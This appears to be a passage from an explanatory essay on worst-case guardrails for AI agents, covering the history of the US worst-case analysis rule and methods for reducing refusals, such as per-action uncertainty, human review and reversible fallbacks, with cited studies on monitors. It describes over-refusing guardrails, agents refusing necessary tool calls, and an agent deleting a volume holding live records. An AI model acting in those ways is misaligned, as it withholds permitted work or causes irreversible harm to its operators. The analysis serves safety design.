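In 1983 the Council drafted guidance that would have applied the rule only above a threshold of probability, much like the minimum probability discussed earlier. Critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely but severe impacts, and the Council withdrew the draft in 1984. It then asked for comments on the rule itself, and most of the 161 responses described problems with worst-case analysis. The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) also complained that the rule had led courts to demand more than the "rule of reason", under which agencies needn't discuss remote and highly speculative consequences.

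The main objection was that the exercise had no natural end. The Council reported the complaint that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable to the scenario. The Supreme Court later quoted this passage (available at FindLaw). The risk researcher Paul Slovic told the Council that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

The 1986 replacement required agencies to summarise the credible scientific evidence and to evaluate impacts by methods that scientists generally accept. It still covered low-probability catastrophes, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support and was not pure conjecture. Excluding unlisted dangers made the task finite. A guardrail that followed the same rule would keep a modelled hypothesis with a tiny posterior but drop the catch-all, since nobody can offer evidence for a specific danger that nobody has described.

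The episode supports a narrow lesson for designers, that an instruction to assume the worst needs a stated limit on what can count as the worst. It is much weaker evidence about whether worst-case analysis improves or worsens decisions. Business and industry sent 81 of the 184 comments on the proposed replacement, and public interest groups sent 30, so the complaints came partly from people who wanted projects to go ahead. A minority of commenters strongly opposed the change.

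In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered a planned ski resort in Washington State. The Forest Service estimated that development around the resort might reduce the local mule deer herd by 15%. The state's game department, which put the herd at more than 30,000, thought the loss could exceed 50%. An appeals court held that if the Forest Service couldn't make a reasoned assessment, it had to prepare a worst-case analysis, even though the Council on Environmental Quality had already dropped that requirement. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the National Environmental Policy Act doesn't require worst-case analysis and that courts should defer to the rule that replaced the requirement. It accepted that the old rule may also have been a permissible way to apply the Act. The Court didn't decide whether worst-case reasoning is sound.

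Neither version of the rule is in force today. The Council on Environmental Quality removed all its regulations under the Act, effective April 2025, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final. The Council had relied on a 1977 presidential order for its power to bind other agencies. After President Trump revoked that order, the Council concluded that it no longer had this power, so the 1986 test was removed for reasons unrelated to its merits. The Act itself still requires agencies to analyse "reasonably foreseeable" effects. According to Scarlett's *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), agencies must do new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and time are not unreasonable.

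## Can refusals be reduced without losing the protection?

Designers can make a worst-case guardrail refuse less often in at least four ways: using a larger ε for unfamiliar actions than for routine ones, setting r below 1, sending doubtful actions to a person, or replacing a refusal with a safer action. The first two change the estimate U(a), and the other two change what happens when it is too high.

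### A larger ε for unfamiliar actions

Suppose C is 0.01 and an agent proposes three actions. The designers set ε for each according to how closely it resembles actions in the guardrail's data.

| Action | h(a) | ε for this action | U(a) with r = 1 | U(a) if ε is 0.011 for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an old log file | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Resize a staging volume | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
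| Run a new vendor's migration tool | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

The guardrail blocks only the migration when each action has its own ε. If all three actions instead share the mean value, 0.011, it blocks all of them and ranks the migration as the safest.

The chance that an unlisted explanation matters depends on which action the agent proposes, but the probability that the catch-all is true does not. The designers could express this with a single ε of 0.03 and a different r for each action (one in 15, one in 30 and 1), and the estimates would be almost the same. Using a small ε for routine actions therefore assumes that unlisted explanations rarely make them harmful. The scheduled job is a counterexample, because a deletion that triggers it looks like hundreds of earlier ones that did no damage.

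The method also needs software that can recognise unfamiliar actions. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that common novelty scores instead measure how unsure a classifier is about which known label to apply, or how far its internal features are from those of its training data. In one test, they trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used feature distance to pick out dogs. The score ranked a random dog picture as less familiar than a random picture from the known classes 53.7% of the time (an AUROC of 0.537), and guessing would give 50%. The classifier had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so it had not learned features that separate them. Larger models, more data and ensembles of models did not solve the problem.

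Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, had more success with text that users send to language models. Their detector learns from about 40,000 harmless requests and flags text that is unlike them. When set to catch 95% of the harmful text, it flagged 2% to 21% of the harmless text on six tests of toxic language, and 22% to 25% on a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On five of six tests that included attacks designed to get round a model's safeguards, it flagged 45% to 88% of the harmless text.

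False alarms matter a great deal when danger is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangerous agent actions, and 10 actions in 10,000 would do harm for an unlisted reason. If the detector also flags 20% of the harmless actions, it flags about 2,000 harmless actions and nine or ten dangerous ones. A flagged action then has about a 0.5% chance of doing harm, which is below the 1% threshold for blocking, so blocking it would be a mistake. If the detector flags only 2% of the harmless actions, the chance rises to about 4.5% and blocking makes sense.

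Evidence on agents themselves is mixed. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores could distinguish successful runs from failed ones, using five language models on four sets of multi-step tasks that require tools. The scores came from the probabilities a model gave to its own words, agreement between repeated runs, or the model's assessment of its own work. The best results had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89, but no type of score was reliable for every model and task. Of 240 results for scores based on word probabilities, 91 were worse than guessing. Bouchard and Chauhan warn against using such scores as a safety gate without testing them on the model and tasks in question. They also calculated the scores after each run had finished, but a guardrail must decide before an action.

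A detector can work well on one kind of error while most failures have other causes. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a critic that looks for tool calls that use the wrong tool or include unsupported details. When agents used unfamiliar tools, only 27% of the failed runs contained such an error. Many of the others failed because the agent invented tools, sent malformed commands or refused to make a necessary call.

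Audits could replace novelty scores for common actions. If engineers review 3,000 similar deletions and find no missing explanations, the 95% upper limit on ε for that kind of deletion is about 0.001. But if they spread 2,000 reviews evenly over 20 kinds of action, each kind gets only 100, and the limit is about 0.03 even if they find no missing explanations. Designers can therefore justify a small ε only for actions the agent takes often.

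### Setting r below 1

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested judging an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. If the catch-all is true, the best case is no harm and the worst is harm. A weight of w on the worst case gives a harm estimate of (1 − ε)·h(a) + ε·w, which is U(a) with r = w. Setting w = 1 gives the worst-case assignment, and w = 1/2 gives the same threshold as minimax regret did when blocking was safe.

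Suppose h(a) is 0.001, ε is 0.02 and C is 0.01. With r = 1, U(a) is about 0.021 and the guardrail blocks the action. It approves the action if r is at most about 0.45.

In Hurwicz's rule, the weight expresses how cautious the designers want to be, so no evidence could show that a weight of 0.45 is too low. The rule also considers only the best and worst cases. Suppose engineers describe 100 kinds of surprise, and one deletion would do harm under only one of them while another would do harm under 99. Both deletions have the same best and worst cases, so they get the same score.

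If r instead estimates how often unlisted explanations lead to harm, incident records can support it. Five past surprises, none of them harmful, would give a 95% upper limit on r of about 0.45, which is just low enough here. In the earlier audit that found 12 surprises, the limit would be about 0.44 if two had done harm and 0.53 if three had.

Designers may not need to estimate r separately, because the decision depends on the product ε·r, the chance that an action does harm for an unlisted reason. If engineers check about 330 similar past actions and find no harm of this kind, the 95% upper limit on ε·r is about 0.009, which is low enough to approve this action. They don't need to count harmless surprises, which are easy to miss.

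The records need to include harmless cases, though. News reports about incidents like the PocketOS deletion show that unlisted dangers exist, but not how many similar actions went well. Engineers also tend to fix the problems they find, so the remaining unlisted explanations may differ from those in the records. An agent's way of choosing actions can also favour hidden harm, so a low rate of harm among human engineers' actions may not apply to the agent's. A lower r still leaves some allowance for the unknown, but U(a) may now be lower than the true overall probability of harm.

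### Asking a person

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst case among its most probable world-models. It can let a mentor, such as a person, choose some of its actions.

At each step, the agent finds the plan with the best worst-case reward. It then draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random from its posteriors, and calculates the reward it would expect from following the mentor if both models were correct. If that reward exceeds the worst-case figure by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor, who chooses the next action. For example, if the two figures are 0.7 and 0.4, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent has a 15% chance of deferring. It also defers whenever every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

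Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, to within an arbitrarily small margin, while its chance of deferring at each step falls towards zero. The agent can outperform the mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.5. In the long run, the agent picks the larger reward more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

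Open-ended work would not meet all the conditions of these proofs. Like the harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues, the proofs require the true world-model to be on the list. They also require the agent to have listed the mentor's actual way of choosing. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the agent stops needing help, and the total number of requests could grow forever even as they become rarer.

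The mentor also differs from someone who reviews a guardrail's blocked actions, because the mentor chooses an action instead of approving the agent's. An engineer may approve an obscure clean-up command that an agent proposes, even if they would never have thought of running it themselves. Cohen and Hutter point out this weakness in systems that rely on a person to step in. We may trust people not to cause a complicated disaster by accident, but they might not recognise the steps that lead to one.

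A later paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), proves that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking its mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can safely ask less and less often only if the mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a class that the algorithm can learn.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards. Its agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen. The proof assumes that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, less reliably as the similarity decreases. Over T steps, the limit on the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe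 a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps give a limit of about 32,000 when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. The average shortfall per step approaches zero, but slowly when n is large. The agent also needs a good measure of similarity. If two volumes look identical to the agent but only one has a scheduled job attached, it has no reason to ask about the second after learning about the first.

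The time people spend on review depends on how many actions the guardrail sends them. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing 2% of the actions takes about 17 hours, or a day's work for roughly two engineers. Reviewing 20% takes about 167 hours, or a day's work for about 21 engineers.

Reviewers also have to stop enough of the harmful actions. If U(a) is 0.03, a reviewer must stop at least two-thirds of them to bring the probability of harm down to 0.01. The paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the probability would fall only to about 0.026. A careful ten-minute check should catch more than a quick look at a permission request, but an engineer could still miss an undocumented job.

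Choosing which actions to review is difficult too. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert in conditions that differed from its training. The tests covered 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks, and no method did best in more than three. Asking at random, at a preset rate, did surprisingly well, and simple confidence scores clearly beat a novelty detector in 10 environments. The experts were computer programs, so the experiment did not test the effects of tired or distracted reviewers.

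### Recovering, undoing and testing

The last option is to replace the proposed action with a safer one. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, borrow an approach from the control of vehicles and robots. In their guardrail, a monitor predicts whether a proposed action would lead to failure, and if so, a fallback policy replaces it.

The designers first define a distance from failure, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle. The guardrail rates each plan by the smallest distance it reaches at any point, and searches for the plan where that distance is largest. If even the best plan reaches failure, the agent is already in a situation it can't escape, so the monitor has to intervene earlier. Pandya and colleagues trained the monitor and the fallback policy together, using a small language model and simulations to determine the outcomes.

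In a driving simulation, the trained model reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. The best general-purpose language model without this training succeeded in 39.5%, and a system with full access to the simulation's state succeeded in 85.2%. However, the monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which the fallback policy could not recover, so it often overestimated the chance of recovery. In a shopping task, the agent had to get the cart below $50 by removing at most five items. The trained model and GPT-4o without special training each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts.

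Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that could only stop the car. It had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation before a crash, but it completed no more drives than the agent without a guardrail. Adding a separately trained recovery policy made little difference, because the monitor checked only one step ahead and often intervened too late.

This approach needs a fixed definition of safety and a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. If nobody puts the scheduled job in the simulator, the fallback policy can't learn to avoid it. The method therefore improves the response to modelled dangers but does little about the catch-all.

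Reversible actions can help even with dangers that nobody has modelled, but designers have to grade the harm, because under a yes-or-no definition a short interruption counts as much as a long one. Suppose losing the records does 100 times as much harm as completing the deletion does good, which corresponds to C = 0.01, and a short outage does only five times as much. On an unfamiliar system with h(a) = 0.005 and ε = 0.03, the expected loss from deleting the volume is about 3.5 times the benefit, so the guardrail blocks it. If the agent instead disconnects the volume and keeps it for 30 days, and engineers can reconnect it whenever something breaks, the expected loss is about 0.17 times the benefit and the guardrail approves.

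This assumes that reconnecting the volume always works. If it works under the modelled hypotheses but can fail when the catch-all is true, the guardrail still approves the action if reconnecting fails in at most about 29% of those cases. If the designers assume the worst here too, the expected loss rises to about 3.0 and the guardrail blocks the action again. PocketOS had backups, but they were on the volume that the agent deleted. Engineers can guard against many such weaknesses by keeping a copy on a separate system and practising a restore.

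The agent could also test for hidden dangers first, for example by deleting a dummy file on staging and checking whether its copy on the live system disappears. In the original deletion example, ε is 0.006 and U(a) is about 0.0110, just above the threshold. Suppose the modelled hypotheses predict that nothing will happen to the live copy, and the test would reveal half of the unlisted dangers. If the live copy survives, ε falls to about 0.003 and U(a) to 0.0080, so the guardrail approves the deletion. Revealing about one in six unlisted dangers would be enough for approval. But the share the test would reveal depends on x, the probability of the result if the catch-all is true, which nobody knows. An hour-long test would also miss a job that runs once a month.

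Similar intermediate responses exist for other systems. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) describes a robot controller that reasons further about partly unfamiliar situations before acting, instead of stopping at once. This can help if the controller finds an explanation that was missing from the list. Huang and colleagues trained a model to add a warning to a risky request and let the main language model answer it. This model correctly classified 95% of harmless requests and 86% of harmful ones, so it raised fewer false alarms than the request-screening models described earlier but missed more harmful requests. The main model can also go ahead despite the warning, so a warning is a poor substitute for a block when the action is irreversible.

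### One deletion under all four changes

With h(a) = 0.005, ε = 0.006 and C = 0.01, the worst-case rule blocks the original deletion. Suppose the undocumented job exists and would copy the deletion to the live system.

| Change | Response | Result | What has to be true for the protection to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ε to 0.001 because the deletion looks routine | U(a) = 0.0060, approve | Records lost | Unlisted dangers rarely affect routine-looking actions |
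| Lower r to 0.34 on the basis of an audit | U(a) = 0.0070, approve | Records lost | Unlisted explanations do harm no more often than the audit suggests |
| Ask an engineer | Depends on the engineer | Records lost unless the engineer knows about the job or finds it | The reviewer can discover what the guardrail's list is missing |
| Copy the live database to a separate system, then delete | Approve once the copy is complete | Outage, then recovery | The copy survives and engineers can restore it |

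The first two changes need only a correct statistical model of the unexplained dangers. The designers must know how often such dangers affect this kind of action and how often they do harm, but they don't need to know about the job. One disaster wouldn't prove the designers wrong, since a threshold of 0.01 accepts some harm. Asking an engineer works only if someone finds the job or at least suspects that it exists.

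The copy protects the records even if nobody suspects the job, provided the job can't reach the copy too. By contrast, a trained fallback policy would work only if its simulator included the job, and a test deletion would work only if the job responded to it. The copy doesn't prevent the outage, so it isn't enough if the company can't tolerate one. Some harms can't be reversed with a backup, such as the automated laboratory releasing a pathogen. To prevent that, the laboratory's designers would have to rely on smaller experiments, human review and their estimates of the unknown.
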